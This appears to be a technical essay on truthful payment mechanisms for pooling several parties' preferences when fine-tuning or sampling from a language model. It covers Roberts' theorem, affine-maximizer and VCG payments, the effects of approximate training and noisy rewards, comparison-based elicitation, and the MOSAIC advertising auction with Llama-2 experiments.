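These counterexamples rule out particular rules. In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved something much more general, that under certain conditions the affine maximizers are the only implementable rules. As Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state it, there must be a finite set of at least three options, each party may attach any real number to each option, and every option must win under some set of reports. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) spells out a further condition, that the rule picks an option outright instead of drawing one at random. Any truthful rule with payments must then choose the option a that maximizes

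k₁V₁(a) + … + kₙVₙ(a) + C(a)

where the weights kᵢ are not negative, at least one of them is positive, and C(a) is a fixed term for each option.

Mishra and Sen present Roberts' theorem as the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers decisions without money. Without payments, when there are three or more options and preferences are unrestricted, the only truthful rules are dictatorships. Payments therefore allow rules that weigh every party's preferences as well as rules that follow one party's, but under Roberts' conditions they allow no others.

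A shared language model doesn't meet the conditions of Roberts' theorem. The outcomes are probability distributions, of which there are infinitely many, and a party's value for an even mixture of two models must be the average of its values for each. Normalization further restricts the values to scores between 0 and 1. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) makes the same point about auctions, where restrictions such as "more items are never worse" are enough to stop the theorem from applying.

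When values are bounded, some truthful rules are not weighted sums. Mishra and Sen describe one with two parties, three options (a, b and c) and values between 0 and 1. It adds up the parties' values for each option, subtracts 1.5 from the total for a, and picks the option with the highest result, except that it never picks b if party 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b. If party 1 values b at 0.2 and c at 0.7, and party 2 values them at 0.9 and 0.1, the rule picks c even though b has the higher total, 1.1 to 0.8. Payments make this rule truthful by capping the extra price that party 1 pays for c over b at 0.5. The max-min rule for two normalized responses is another example, because its outcome depends on the ratio of the gaps, which no weighted sum can reproduce.

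Mishra and Sen also show that much of the theorem holds for bounded values. If a rule treats all options alike, and each party's values can be anything in an open interval, the rule must still maximize a weighted sum of those values. This result would apply to a provider choosing outright among three or more candidate models, with no penalty that favours any of them, if the parties' values for the candidates could vary that freely. Neither theorem applies to randomized models with normalized rewards and a penalty, for which the only general test is cyclic monotonicity.

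Designers can also build a rule to pass the test from the start. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes how designers of learned auctions train a neural network to compute a convex function, then take the outcome from its slopes. This approach limits them to a narrower family of mechanisms.

### Weights and fixed terms

Exact truthfulness therefore rules out some ideas of fairness, but with an affine maximizer the provider can still choose a weight for each party and a fixed term for each model. The fixed term can include anything that doesn't depend on the reports. Besides the distance penalty, the provider could use it to add a reward model of its own, for instance to protect people who are not parties, or to exclude some models altogether.

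A weight kᵢ multiplies party i's value in the objective without changing what the model is worth to the party, so the payment has to undo it. In auctions of this type, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment*, divide each bidder's charge by its own weight:

pᵢ = (1/kᵢ) · [J₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − J₋ᵢ(π)]

Here J₋ᵢ contains the other parties' weighted values and the fixed term.

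In the earlier example, parties A and B score responses x and y at (1, 0.4) and (0.7, 1), with λ = 0.5. If the provider gives B a weight of 2, the totals are equal and the model splits 50–50. B's reward rises from 0.806 to 0.85, and A's falls from 0.787 to 0.7. Each party's participation now lowers the rest of the objective by 0.085, but B pays only half of that, 0.043, because its weight is 2. If the provider charged B the full 0.085, B could raise its utility from 0.765 to 0.787 by understating its preference for y and reporting (0.85, 1). A higher weight gives a party more influence and makes that influence cheaper, so a provider could use weights to help parties with less money.

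For payments to make reports truthful, the provider must fix the weight on each party's reward before it sees the reports. With a KL penalty, the max-min model is also the best model for some weighted sum of the rewards, but those weights depend on which party is worst off. A party can therefore raise its weight by reporting lower scores, and payments can't remove that incentive.

### How much freedom the payments leave

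Once the provider has chosen a training rule, it can't discount the payments and still make honest reporting each party's best choice. In the original, unweighted example, if A paid half the affine-maximizer price, its utility would be 0.744 with an honest report and 0.776 if it exaggerated its scores to (1, 0).

Sun and colleagues say that a training rule has payment equivalence if its truthful payments differ only by amounts the paying party's report can't affect. The idea goes back to work on Groves' payments for public decisions. Green and Laffont showed that these payments are the only truthful ones when preferences are unrestricted, and Holmstrom (1979) later investigated whether this still holds when the range of possible preferences is narrower.

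For two neighbouring types s and t, truthfulness requires the price difference p_t − p_s to lie between −ℓ(t→s) and ℓ(s→t). The gap between these limits is the change in each response's probability times the change in the party's score for it, summed over the responses. If the model changes smoothly with the reports, this gap shrinks faster than the distance between the types. When a chain of small steps connects two distant types, the total gap along the chain therefore falls to zero as the steps get smaller. This fixes the price difference between the two types.

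If sizes are public, the possible reward models form a connected set, and Sun and colleagues show that every implementable training rule has payment equivalence (their Proposition 4.6). Private sizes are harder because they are whole numbers and can't change in small steps. Sun and colleagues get around this by considering a party that reports the same score for every response. Its size has no effect on the trained model, so its payment can't depend on its size. Any two types can then be connected by moving from the first type's scores to the flat ones, changing the size there, and moving to the second type's scores. Their Theorem 4.9 establishes payment equivalence for any implementable and continuous rule that has such a report, and Corollary 4.10 applies this to every continuous welfare-maximizing rule.

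The KL and χ² penalties give continuous rules, but total variation does not. If the starting model gives each of two responses half the time, the trained model does not change until the parties' totals for the two responses differ by 2λ, and then it always gives the better one. Continuity is sufficient for unique payments but not necessary, so the payments may still be unique under total variation. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* describes all the possible payments for rules where they are not unique.

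Theorem 4.11 is a lower bound on truthful payments that follows from payment equivalence. For a continuous welfare-maximizing rule, any truthful payment equals the affine-maximizer payment plus a fee that depends only on the other parties' reports and the reference model. A party with flat scores pays nothing under the affine-maximizer rule, so it pays only the fee. If the provider never pays the parties, the fee therefore can't be negative, and every party must pay at least the affine-maximizer amount.

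The upper limit is much looser. Individual rationality against a baseline of zero forces the fee close to zero only in some cases. In Sun and colleagues' example, the reference model almost never gives the response that one party wants, and all the others want the opposite. That party gets almost nothing from the trained model, so the provider can charge it almost nothing. In other cases the fee can be large. Given B's report, a truthful A with one member gets a utility of at least 0.59 whatever its scores, so the provider could add a fixed fee of 0.59 to A's bill. With the scores from the example, A would be left with 0.11, compared with the 0.61 it would get by staying silent and paying nothing.

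A provider that knows how the parties' preferences are related can set such fees precisely. Sun, Xia and colleagues give the example of two bidders whose values for an item always add up to 1. One bidder's report then reveals the other's value, so the seller can charge the winner exactly what the item is worth to them without giving anyone a reason to lie. A truthful payment rule can therefore leave a party with no net gain.

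### Parties that report comparisons

All of this assumes that each party hands over a reward model. In practice, the provider often receives only comparisons between pairs of responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model on these comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

Payments can still make truthful reporting worthwhile if the provider fits a reward model to each party's comparisons. False comparisons produce a false reward model, which the payments already make unprofitable. But honest comparisons must recover the party's true scores, including their scale in money, which the provider can't learn from comparisons alone.

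If the provider pools everyone's comparisons, the training rule changes. Suppose one party scores x above y by 4 points and another scores x below y by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they choose x 98% and 27% of the time, so with equal numbers of comparisons from each, x wins 62.5% of the pool. A reward model fitted to the pool puts x ahead by only 0.51, while the average of the two parties' gaps is 1.5. Pooling plays down strong preferences, so the model no longer maximizes the sum of the parties' rewards, and the affine-maximizer payment is the wrong one to charge.

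Researchers have therefore treated comparisons as a separate problem. Rawat contrasts VCG-style payments for reported reward models with strategyproof methods for reported preferences, which give up some quality in the final model. Rawat also points to older payment schemes that reward subjective answers nobody can check. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies workers who compare responses over many rounds. Its definition of truthfulness requires that honest feedback earn a worker more total influence or payment over all the rounds. A mechanism could meet that definition and still let a worker gain from a lie in a single round, whereas the affine-maximizer payment rules out such a gain for each report.

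## Do the guarantees survive real training and noisy reports?

The proof that honesty is a party's best choice assumes that the provider finds the exact maximum of its training objective and knows every party's scores perfectly. Neither assumption holds in real training. Exact payments for n parties also require n further training runs, because each party's affine-maximizer payment depends on the model the others would have got without that party. Five hospitals that share one model to save money would have to fund six runs, five of them only to calculate payments.

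### Cheaper ways to compute the bill

Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The checkpoint shortcut uses the intermediate copies of the model routinely saved during training. To bill party i, the provider finds the saved copy with the highest J₋ᵢ (the objective without party i's reward) and uses it in place of π₋ᵢ, the model it would have trained without party i. This needs no further training, and the payment can't be negative because the final model is one of the copies. But party i's report influences the training and therefore which copies exist. Sun and colleagues accept that this breaks strict truthfulness but argue that the dependence is too complex for a party to exploit in practice.

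The earlier two-party example suggests that exploiting it can be easy. Party A scores responses x and y at 1 and 0.4, party B scores them at 0.7 and 1, and λ is 0.5. With honest reports, training raises the probability of x from 50% to 64.6%, so all the saved copies lie in that range. Training without B would have raised it to 76.9%, which no saved copy reaches. The final model therefore has the highest J₋ᵢ of the copies used to calculate B's bill, and B pays nothing.

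B can now gain by exaggerating. If it reports (0.4, 1), the totals for x and y are equal, so the model stays at the reference. B's average reward rises from 0.806 to 0.85, and it still pays nothing. Under the exact payment, the same lie would have cost B 0.085 and lowered its utility from 0.787 to 0.765. The lie is easy to find, since B only has to lower the score of the response it likes less.

The same thing can happen in any training run. If every step raises J but lowers party i's own value, then J₋ᵢ rises at every step, so the final model is the best copy for the others and party i pays nothing. The shortcut therefore fails to charge the parties that the shared model is moving away from, and they have an obvious reason to pull it back. A's value rises during training, so the shortcut does charge A, but only 0.065 instead of 0.087.

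The early-stopping shortcut trains a model without party i, as the exact method does, but ends the run early. The payment equals the exact one minus a discount that party i can't influence, because it depends only on the other parties' reports. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that the shortcut preserves truthfulness "theoretically". However, some payments become negative. Suppose a third party, C, gives x and y the same score, so its exact payment is zero. If the run without C stops when the probability of x reaches 60%, it ends with an objective of 1.570, while the final model reaches 1.572. The provider then owes C the difference of 0.002.

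Sun and colleagues see a trade-off between guarantees and the amount of computation required, because their Theorem 4.11 ties truthful payments to the affine-maximizer amount. They leave open whether an efficient exact method exists.

With the KL penalty, there is an exact formula that needs no further runs. Party i's scores enter the trained model only through the factor exp(wᵢrᵢ(y)/λ), so the provider can divide that factor out and recover π₋ᵢ from the final model π. The payment becomes

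pᵢ = wᵢvᵢ(π) + λ·log E_π[exp(−wᵢrᵢ(y)/λ)]

where both terms are averages over the final model's own responses. For A this gives 0.787 − 0.700 = 0.087, as before.

The second average is hard to estimate because it depends mostly on responses that party i dislikes, which the final model may almost never produce. For example, a party might have 20 members, with λ = 1, and the final model might almost always give the party's favourite response, which scores 1, but give a response that scores 0 once in 100,000 times. The correct payment is then about 8.5. A provider that samples 10,000 responses will probably see only the favourite and conclude that the party owes nothing.

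### When training misses the best model

Sun and colleagues' claim about early stopping also requires the deployed model to be the true maximizer of J. The shortcut changes only the part of a party's payment that the party can't influence, so it doesn't weaken the incentive to report truthfully. But if the main training run falls short of the maximum, a party may gain by making a different report that leads to a better model.

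*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) studies this problem in auctions that sell many items at once to bidders who value combinations of items. Finding the best allocation can take too long to compute, but computing VCG payments from a faster, approximate method's result can remove the incentive to bid honestly. The paper's simplest example has one item, worth $2 million to Alice, $1.7 million to Bob and $1 million to Carol. Under VCG, Alice would win and pay Bob's bid. Suppose a faulty method instead gives the item to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but then Bob would want to bid below her, and so on, so no bid is best regardless of what the others do.

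In such a mechanism, a party's utility still equals the total objective minus a constant. Nisan and Ronen point out that a party's only reason to lie is therefore to help the algorithm find a better outcome.

Incomplete fine-tuning gives parties the same reason to exaggerate. Suppose the provider's training always stops when the log-odds of x against y reach half the value that complete training would give. With honest reports from A and B, the model then gives x 57.4% of the time instead of 64.6%, and the objective is 1.567 instead of 1.572. If A reports (1, 0.1), the exaggeration exactly offsets the early stop, so the model gives x 64.6% of the time. A gains 0.005, even if the provider computes every π₋ᵢ exactly.

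This lie is harmless because it gives the provider the model it wanted. But B could make the same correction by claiming to like x and y equally. If both do it, the model overshoots to 71.1% and the objective falls back to 1.567. Each party therefore has to guess whether the other will correct the provider's mistake, and truthful mechanisms are supposed to make such guessing unnecessary.

However, no lie can raise J above its true maximum, so a party can gain at most the amount by which honest training falls short of that maximum. With the KL penalty, this shortfall is λ·KL(π̂ ‖ π), where π̂ is the model the provider actually reaches and π is the best one. A provider that could measure the shortfall could tell the parties the most they could gain by lying, but it can't determine the shortfall from ordinary training.

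Nisan and Ronen propose the second-chance mechanism to deal with this. Along with its report, each party may submit an appeal, a rule that suggests a different input for the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on every suggested input, then uses the original reports to pick the best result. A party that thinks a lie would help can therefore report honestly and submit the lie as an appeal. Nisan and Ronen claim only that a party would then have no lie it believes to be better, which is weaker than proving that none exists. In fine-tuning, every appeal would require another full training run.

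### Choosing from a fixed list of models

A simpler remedy preserves exact truthfulness. The provider fixes a list of models before it sees any reports, then picks the model on the list with the highest J. It can check every entry, so it is certain to find the maximum. It uses the same list to find each π₋ᵢ. Nisan and Ronen call such an algorithm maximal in its range. The usual proof of truthfulness applies, with the list in place of all possible models.

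Suppose the list for A and B contains five models, which give x 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time. With honest reports, the provider picks the 75% model. The objective is then 1.560, slightly below the 1.572 it could reach without the list. Without A, the provider would have picked the 25% model. A's value is 0.85, it pays 0.15 and its utility is 0.70. If A exaggerates by reporting (1, 0), the provider still picks the 75% model and A's payment doesn't change. If A understates by reporting (1, 0.7), the provider picks the 50% model and A's utility falls to 0.69.

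Nisan and Ronen prove that when an auction of many items combines VCG payments with an algorithm that doesn't always find the best outcome, it can be truthful only if, apart from ties, it always picks the best outcome from some fixed set. The same is true of affine-maximizer payments. They also show that unless such a mechanism always finds the true optimum, there are cases in which it doesn't give an item to the only bidder who wants it.

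It isn't clear whether this result carries over to language models. Nisan and Ronen leave open whether it holds when values have an upper limit, as normalized rewards do, or when the algorithm is random, as training usually is. So a truthful method that uses affine-maximizer payments, inexact training and no fixed list may exist, but we can't assume that a given training run is truthful.

The list can also fail individual parties. If no listed model does what a hospital wants, the hospital can report its scores honestly and still have no effect. The provider writes the list, so it decides in advance which compromises are possible.

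### What the Llama-2 experiments show

Sun and colleagues use a list of this kind in their experiments. They start from Llama-2 7B and set up two games, each with two parties:

| Game | Data used to prepare the starting model | Party 1 wants | Party 2 wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues | harmlessness | humor |
| Reddit summaries | human comparisons of summaries | faithfulness or summary quality | the other of the two |

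An existing reward model represents each of these preferences. Sun and colleagues train a separate model on each reward model, then combine the trained models using Rewarded Soups, which averages their weights in different proportions. The resulting blends form the list, and the provider picks the one with the highest objective under a KL penalty. The method's inventors report that the blends perform about as well as models trained on several rewards together, with much less computation.

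In each game the parties' sizes are 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. Party 1 lies in one of two ways while party 2 stays honest. In the first, it reports α times its true size, which requires no knowledge of party 2. In the second, it reports β·r₁ + (1 − β)·r₂ instead of its true scores r₁, where r₂ is the scores from party 2's reward model. With β = 2, it reports twice its own scores minus party 2's scores. This lie targets the responses on which the parties disagree, but party 1 has to know what party 2 wants.

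Sun and colleagues scale all rewards to between 0 and 1 before comparing results. Without payments, party 1's value rises as α or β increases above 1, so it gains from both lies. With the affine-maximizer payment, the amount party 1 pays also rises, and its utility is highest at α = 1 and β = 1 in every case.

An appendix gives numbers for games with three parties, which Sun and colleagues simulated from previously published scores. In one, parties of 4, 5 and 3 members want helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The party that wants helpfulness misstates its size:

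| Claimed size ÷ true size | Its value | Its payment | Its utility | Total objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 1 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

If the party claims three times its size, it gets the model it likes best, but it pays 6.51 for something worth 4.00 to it. If it claims 1.5 times its size, nothing changes, because the provider still picks the same model from the list. With a list, a party may therefore do no better by being honest than by lying moderately, though it does no worse either.

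The last two columns always differ by 6.51, which is the highest objective the other two parties could reach on their own and the constant in the proof of truthfulness. Once the provider picks the model with the highest objective, honest reporting must do best. A different experimental result would most likely have come from a bug.

Another simulation gave five parties random preferences over ten outcomes and was repeated 100,000 times. One party misreported its preferences by moving ε points from its least favourite outcome to its favourite. At ε = 0.01, its value rose by 0.0087 on average and its utility fell by 0.0008. Doubling ε from 0.001 to 0.002 doubled the gain in value but quadrupled the loss in utility. This matches the theory, which predicts that small lies reduce utility very little.

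The experiments do add evidence that exaggerating can benefit a party when real models are used. With a short list of blends, exaggeration might not have changed the provider's choice, but in these games it did, and the liar benefited. The experiments don't test how real parties behave, because no people took part. Each party is a reward model whose scores count as its true preferences by definition. A different kind of study would be needed to find out whether a hospital would understand the payment rule, trust it, or know its own scores well enough to follow it.

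The experiment is also truthful partly because Sun and colleagues make the blends from reward models that everyone already knows, so lies affect only which blend the provider picks. In a real service, the parties would supply the reward models and the provider would train the blends on them. A party could then change the list of blends by lying, as it can change the saved copies in the checkpoint shortcut. To keep the guarantee, the provider would have to train the blends on its own reward models before asking for reports, and use the reports only to choose among the blends.

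### How much a party can gain from noise

Even a provider that finds the exact maximum may be using the wrong scores. Sun and colleagues model this by having the provider train on a noisy version of the reward model rᵢ that party i reports. They prove (Theorem 4.12) that if the noisy score of every response is within ε of the reported one, party i can gain at most 2wᵢε by misreporting its reward model.

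To see why, suppose party i reports honestly. For any model, the party's average reward under the noisy scores is within ε of its true average, so the noisy objective is within wᵢε of the true one. The provider picks the model that maximizes the noisy objective, which can be up to wᵢε too high for that model and up to wᵢε too low for the truly best one. J for the chosen model is therefore at most 2wᵢε below its true maximum, and no lie can raise J above that maximum. Noise in the other parties' scores doesn't matter because the payment uses their scores as the provider has them.

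Sun and colleagues argue that parties will tend to be honest if finding a better lie costs more than the possible gain, 2wᵢε. The guarantee is weakest for large parties, because the possible gain grows with a party's size and the cost of finding a good lie probably doesn't.

The limit can also be too loose to show that the payments help. In the two-party example, A gains 0.094 by exaggerating when there are no payments. With ε = 0.05, the theorem caps A's gain at 0.1, so even a payment scheme that did nothing would meet the limit.

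With the KL penalty, the real risk is much smaller. An honest party's loss from noise is λ·KL(π̂ ‖ π), where π̂ is now the model trained on its noisy scores. Since those scores shift the exponent by at most wᵢε/λ for each response, a standard inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma caps the loss at

wᵢ²ε²/(2λ)

For A, this bound is 0.0025, a fortieth of the theorem's limit. It is tighter than the theorem's whenever wᵢε is less than 4λ.

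Both limits depend on ε, and Sun and colleagues don't estimate how large it is for a neural reward model. It may well be large, because the theorem requires the error to be small for every possible response, including gibberish unlike anything that annotators compared, where the scores are unreliable. If a reward model gives a single strange response a score of 0.9 instead of 0, then ε is at least 0.9. With scores between 0 and 1, a party can never gain more than wᵢ in value, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee once ε reaches 0.5.

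The proof needs a weaker assumption than the theorem states, though. It uses only the error in the party's *average* reward for two models, the one the provider picks and the one that is actually best. Wrong scores for responses that neither model produces don't affect the guarantee. But training favors responses with high scores, so it tends to select ones that the reward model overrates. The relevant error is therefore probably smaller than the worst case but larger than the error on typical responses.

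A fixed list of models also helps here, because the provider only needs to know how much each party likes each model on the list. It can learn this by asking the party to score a sample of each model's responses. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the average of 400 of them has a standard error of at most 0.025. The models can't be trained to exploit these scores, because the provider collects them after training ends.

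Theorem 4.12 still assumes that the provider maximizes the noisy objective exactly. If training falls short of that maximum, then by the same argument the limit on the party's gain increases by the shortfall.

### Payments computed from comparisons

Sun and colleagues take ε as given, whereas Landolt and colleagues derive it from the number of questions each party answers. The planner in Landolt's paper has to divide a burden, such as cuts in household electricity use, among people whose costs are private. People find it hard to put a price on a colder living room, so the planner asks them to choose between two options at a time.

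The method makes two main assumptions. Each person's cost must be a weighted sum of d known features of the outcome, with weights that only the person knows. The choices must also follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a consistency that the planner knows. The planner then proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses K pairs of options for each person to compare.
2. It fits the person's weights to their answers by maximum likelihood, using nobody else's answers.
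3. It finds the outcome with the lowest total estimated cost.
4. It computes VCG payments from the estimated costs.

There may be far too many pairs to ask about, so the choice of questions matters. If every question varied only the temperature in the bedroom, the planner would learn nothing about the kitchen. Landolt and colleagues therefore use D-optimal design, a statistical method that spreads the questions so that the answers together give as much information as possible about all the weights. The planner needs at most d(d+1)/2 different pairs, which it repeats until it has K answers. The remaining error depends on the number of features, not the number of possible outcomes.

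With high probability, the error in the estimated difference between any two outcomes is at most ε_K, which is roughly proportional to d/√K. Halving this bound takes about four times as many questions. A person can gain at most ε_K by answering falsely instead of honestly. An honest person can end up with a net loss, but of at most ε_K. If all N people are honest, the total cost is at most about N·ε_K above the minimum.

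The constant in front of d/√K also depends on how strong the preferences are. If a person chooses one option 99% of the time, each answer gives little information about how much better that option is. In the error bound, ε_K is about six times as large when options can differ by up to 5 points as when all differences are close to zero.

In a second version of the method, the planner repeats the decision over many rounds. It alternates between asking questions and making decisions based on what it has learned, and makes more decisions each time. For example, after 1,000 questions in the first stage it makes 833 decisions, and by the hundredth stage it makes 8,333. While it asks questions, it pays everyone the same amount whatever they answer. Over T rounds, the most a person can gain from lying grows no faster than about T^(2/3). The limit on the average gain per round therefore shrinks as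 T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. This guarantee is weaker than exact truthfulness because the total gain from a well-chosen lie may keep growing.

Landolt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electricity market. The planner needs households to shift 15 kWh of heating and cooling in total. Each household has 15 options, so there are 225 possible comparisons, and its discomfort grows with the square of the energy it shifts in each room. One household lies by answering as if its cost parameters, which range from 0.1 to 0.5 dollars per kWh², were higher or lower than they are. The comparison is with a pay-as-bid rule, which simply pays each household its estimated cost. The table shows the largest gain in any of the simulation runs, after 1,000 questions:

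| Shift in the claimed cost parameters | Gain under pay-as-bid | Gain under VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Under VCG payments, the most that any of these lies gained in any run was 0.03, compared with 0.22 under pay-as-bid. The errors also shrank at the rates given by the theorems. As in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the participants were simulated, and they answered according to the model that the method assumes.

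That model raises a problem with human participants, because an honest answer, as Landolt and colleagues define it, is partly random. A careful person who always picks the option they prefer isn't lying in the ordinary sense, but the planner will conclude that they care enormously about every choice.

An appendix describes how the planner could estimate a person's consistency when it is unknown. The planner offers the person two copies of the same outcome, one with a larger payment, and records how often they choose the larger payment. But almost anyone would choose it every time, whether or not they compare room temperatures carefully, so this test seems likely to measure the wrong kind of consistency.

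A provider could adapt the method to a language model, but only with a small number of features. If a party's reward were a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers with which Llama-2 7B represents a piece of text internally, the theorems would require more than 8 million comparisons from each party. If the reward were instead a mixture of two published reward models, such as harmlessness and humor, the theorems would require at least four comparisons, and a few hundred might give a useful estimate. The provider could then choose from a list of blends prepared in advance, so that the proofs would cover both the list and the payments. This approach would require each party's preferences to be some mixture of the published ones. Landolt and colleagues list the case where the assumed model of preferences is wrong as an open problem.

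## Can the payments be applied to a model's answers instead of its training?

A provider that chooses from a fixed list of models can compute exact payments and keep the proof of truthfulness. Soumalias and colleagues take a similar approach in their advertising auction, MOSAIC (Mechanism for Optimally Sampling and Aggregating LLM Outputs with Incentive Compatibility), but the list contains replies to one question. The platform generates several candidate replies and uses the advertisers' reports to set the probability of showing each one to the user.

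### How MOSAIC picks a reply

The platform takes three steps:

1. It draws M candidate replies from a language model, the generator.
2. Each advertiser scores every candidate, and the platform adds up the scores to get a total r(y) for each reply y.
3. The platform draws one candidate, with chances proportional to exp(r(y)/λ) · π₀(y)/π_gen(y).

Here π₀ is the reference model and π_gen is the generator. The exponential is the same as in the formula for the best fine-tuned model. The ratio corrects for the difference between the two models by giving less weight to a reply that the generator produces more often than the reference model does.

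Suppose the reference model mentions a music school in 1% of its replies, the school's score is 5 for a mention and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1. The best fine-tuned model would mention the school 60% of the time. If the platform used the reference model as the generator and drew 20 candidates, there would be an 82% chance that none mentioned the school. The platform then could not choose a reply that mentioned it, however high the school's score.

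Soumalias and colleagues therefore use a "context-aware" generator, which is the reference model with an added instruction to try to mention the advertisers, each with a short description. Say this generator mentions the school half the time. If two of four candidates do so, the platform returns one of those two with a probability of 60%, the same as the probability that the fine-tuned model would mention the school. Without the correction for using a different generator, the platform's probability would be over 99%.

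As the number of candidates, M, grows, the probability of each reply approaches its probability under the best fine-tuned model. But the number of candidates the proof requires grows with the square of the number of possible replies, which is astronomically large for text. Only experiments can show whether 20 candidates are enough.

### Why honesty pays with only three candidates

For any given list of candidates, the draw exactly solves a small version of the training problem. In this version, the possible outcomes are lotteries over the list, and the ratios π₀(y)/π_gen(y), rescaled to add up to one, replace the reference model. The platform needs only one line of arithmetic, and the solution is exact even if the list has only three entries and represents the full set of replies badly.

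Soumalias and colleagues derive the payments from Rochet's condition. With the other advertisers' scores fixed, the probabilities of the replies are the gradient of a convex function of advertiser i's scores, so truthful payments exist. This function equals the advertiser's utility up to a constant. They set the constant so that an honest advertiser's utility is λ · log E₋ᵢ[exp(rᵢ(y)/λ)], as under the affine-maximizer payment with a KL penalty. Here E₋ᵢ averages over the replies on the list, instead of all possible responses, using their probabilities when advertiser i's scores are set to zero. The payment is also the same, λ times the KL divergence between the reply distributions with and without the advertiser.

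Soumalias and colleagues object to VCG because no platform can compute the exact best distribution. That objection applies to payments calculated over all replies. If the platform instead calculates affine-maximizer payments over the list of candidate replies, it gets MOSAIC's payments, so the two methods are closer than the paper suggests.

The earlier example with parties A and B shows what goes wrong when the platform selects from a list but charges as if it had found the best model overall. A scores replies x and y at 1 and 0.4, B scores them at 0.7 and 1, λ is 0.5, and the reference model writes each reply half the time. The platform draws three candidates from the reference model and gets x twice and y once.

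| A's report (x, y) | Chance of x | A's utility, charged over all replies | A's utility, charged over the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest (1, 0.4) | 0.785 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| understated (1, 0.75) | 0.644 | 0.700 | 0.772 |

The extra copy of x makes the platform choose x too often. Under the payment for the full problem, this error hurts A, so A gains 0.023 by understating its preference to correct it. Under MOSAIC's payment, A loses 0.025 by telling the same lie, and Soumalias and colleagues prove that honesty is best for every possible list of candidates.

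The proof takes the list of candidates as given, but an advertiser can influence it. The context-aware generator uses descriptions that the advertisers write, and Soumalias and colleagues expect advertisers to optimize them, as website owners optimize pages for search engines. They ask only that descriptions be factually accurate and easy to check. MOSAIC gives advertisers a reason to score the candidates honestly but no particular reason to write neutral descriptions.

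Without the constant, the rule would be truthful but would attract the wrong advertisers. The formula would contain only the total scores of all the advertisers, so each would get the same utility from a question. A company selling virtual private networks would gain as much from a question about guitar lessons as a music school would, so it would have a reason to take part, and the generator would then try to work its product into the candidates. With the constant, which Soumalias and colleagues call an offset, an advertiser gains only if its own scores make a difference.

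### "Almost" individually rational

Sun and colleagues prove that honest parties never end up below zero, while Soumalias and colleagues say that this guarantee is impossible in their setting. Both are right because they make different assumptions about the scores. Sun and colleagues rule out negative scores, so even a silent party ends up with at least zero.

In MOSAIC, scores have no lower limit. Soumalias and colleagues describe each advertiser by its own language model, πᵢ, and compute the advertiser's score for a reply y as log(πᵢ(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the reference model. A score of 3 means that the advertiser's model is about 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the reply. The score is negative if the advertiser's model is less likely to write it, and may be very low for a reply that praises a competitor.

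Suppose an advertiser scores two candidate answers at −1 and −4, and the model would be equally likely to give either one without the advertiser's report. If the advertiser stays silent, its expected score is −2.5. If it reports honestly and λ = 1, it pays 0.50, and its expected score minus the payment is −1.64. That is better than silence but still below zero. The platform could give the advertiser a subsidy, but truthfulness requires that the subsidy not depend on the advertiser's own report. Since scores can be arbitrarily low, no fixed subsidy is always enough.

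Soumalias and colleagues' guarantee still contains the qualification "almost". An advertiser with a score of zero for every candidate pays nothing and gets nothing, and an advertiser with no negative scores never has a negative expected utility. These advertisers are in the same position as Sun and colleagues' parties.

As under the affine-maximizer payment, an honest advertiser also does at least as well as it would by staying silent, provided the list of candidates stays the same. With the context-aware generator, however, an advertiser that stays out removes its description from the instructions, so the platform writes different candidates. Neither guarantee covers the comparison between taking part and staying out in that case.

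All of these guarantees also hold on average over the random draw of a reply. The payment depends on each candidate reply's probability of being drawn, not on which one the platform draws, so an advertiser can pay for a reply that doesn't mention it.

### What the experiments measured

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with Llama-2-7b-chat, a version of the Llama-2 7B model tuned for conversation. They wrote 50 user questions, paired each with two fictional advertisers, and ran each question with 25 random seeds, for 1,250 runs. Each advertiser's model was the same Llama model with an instruction to advertise the advertiser's brand.

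Four candidates from the context-aware generator produced replies closer to the target distribution than 20 candidates from the reference model did. With 20 context-aware candidates, the result nearly matched the benchmark. Sampling from the target distribution would have required training a model for each question, so the benchmark was instead how probable the reference model's own replies are under that model. The evidence that MOSAIC has nearly converged at 20 candidates is therefore indirect.

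When the reference model generated the candidates, advertisers gained nothing from taking part, and their average reward may have fallen slightly. When the context-aware generator produced them, advertisers gained a lot, and the platform collected a good part of the gain as revenue. To measure the gain, Soumalias and colleagues had to estimate what each advertiser's reward would have been if it had stayed out, which they did using the candidates that happened not to name its brand.

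With context-aware candidates, the correlation between an advertiser's utility and its reward was 0.8 with the offset and 0.4 without it. Advertisers' average utility was also positive with the offset and very negative without it. With candidates from the reference model, the offset raised average utility but left it below zero.

Tests with a smaller Google model gave similar results, as did tests with five and ten advertisers, where 20 candidates were again enough by the same measure. On a single graphics processor, writing one reply took 12 seconds and writing 20 took 60.5, about five times as long. A platform can write the candidates in parallel so the user doesn't wait longer, but it still has to do the extra computing.

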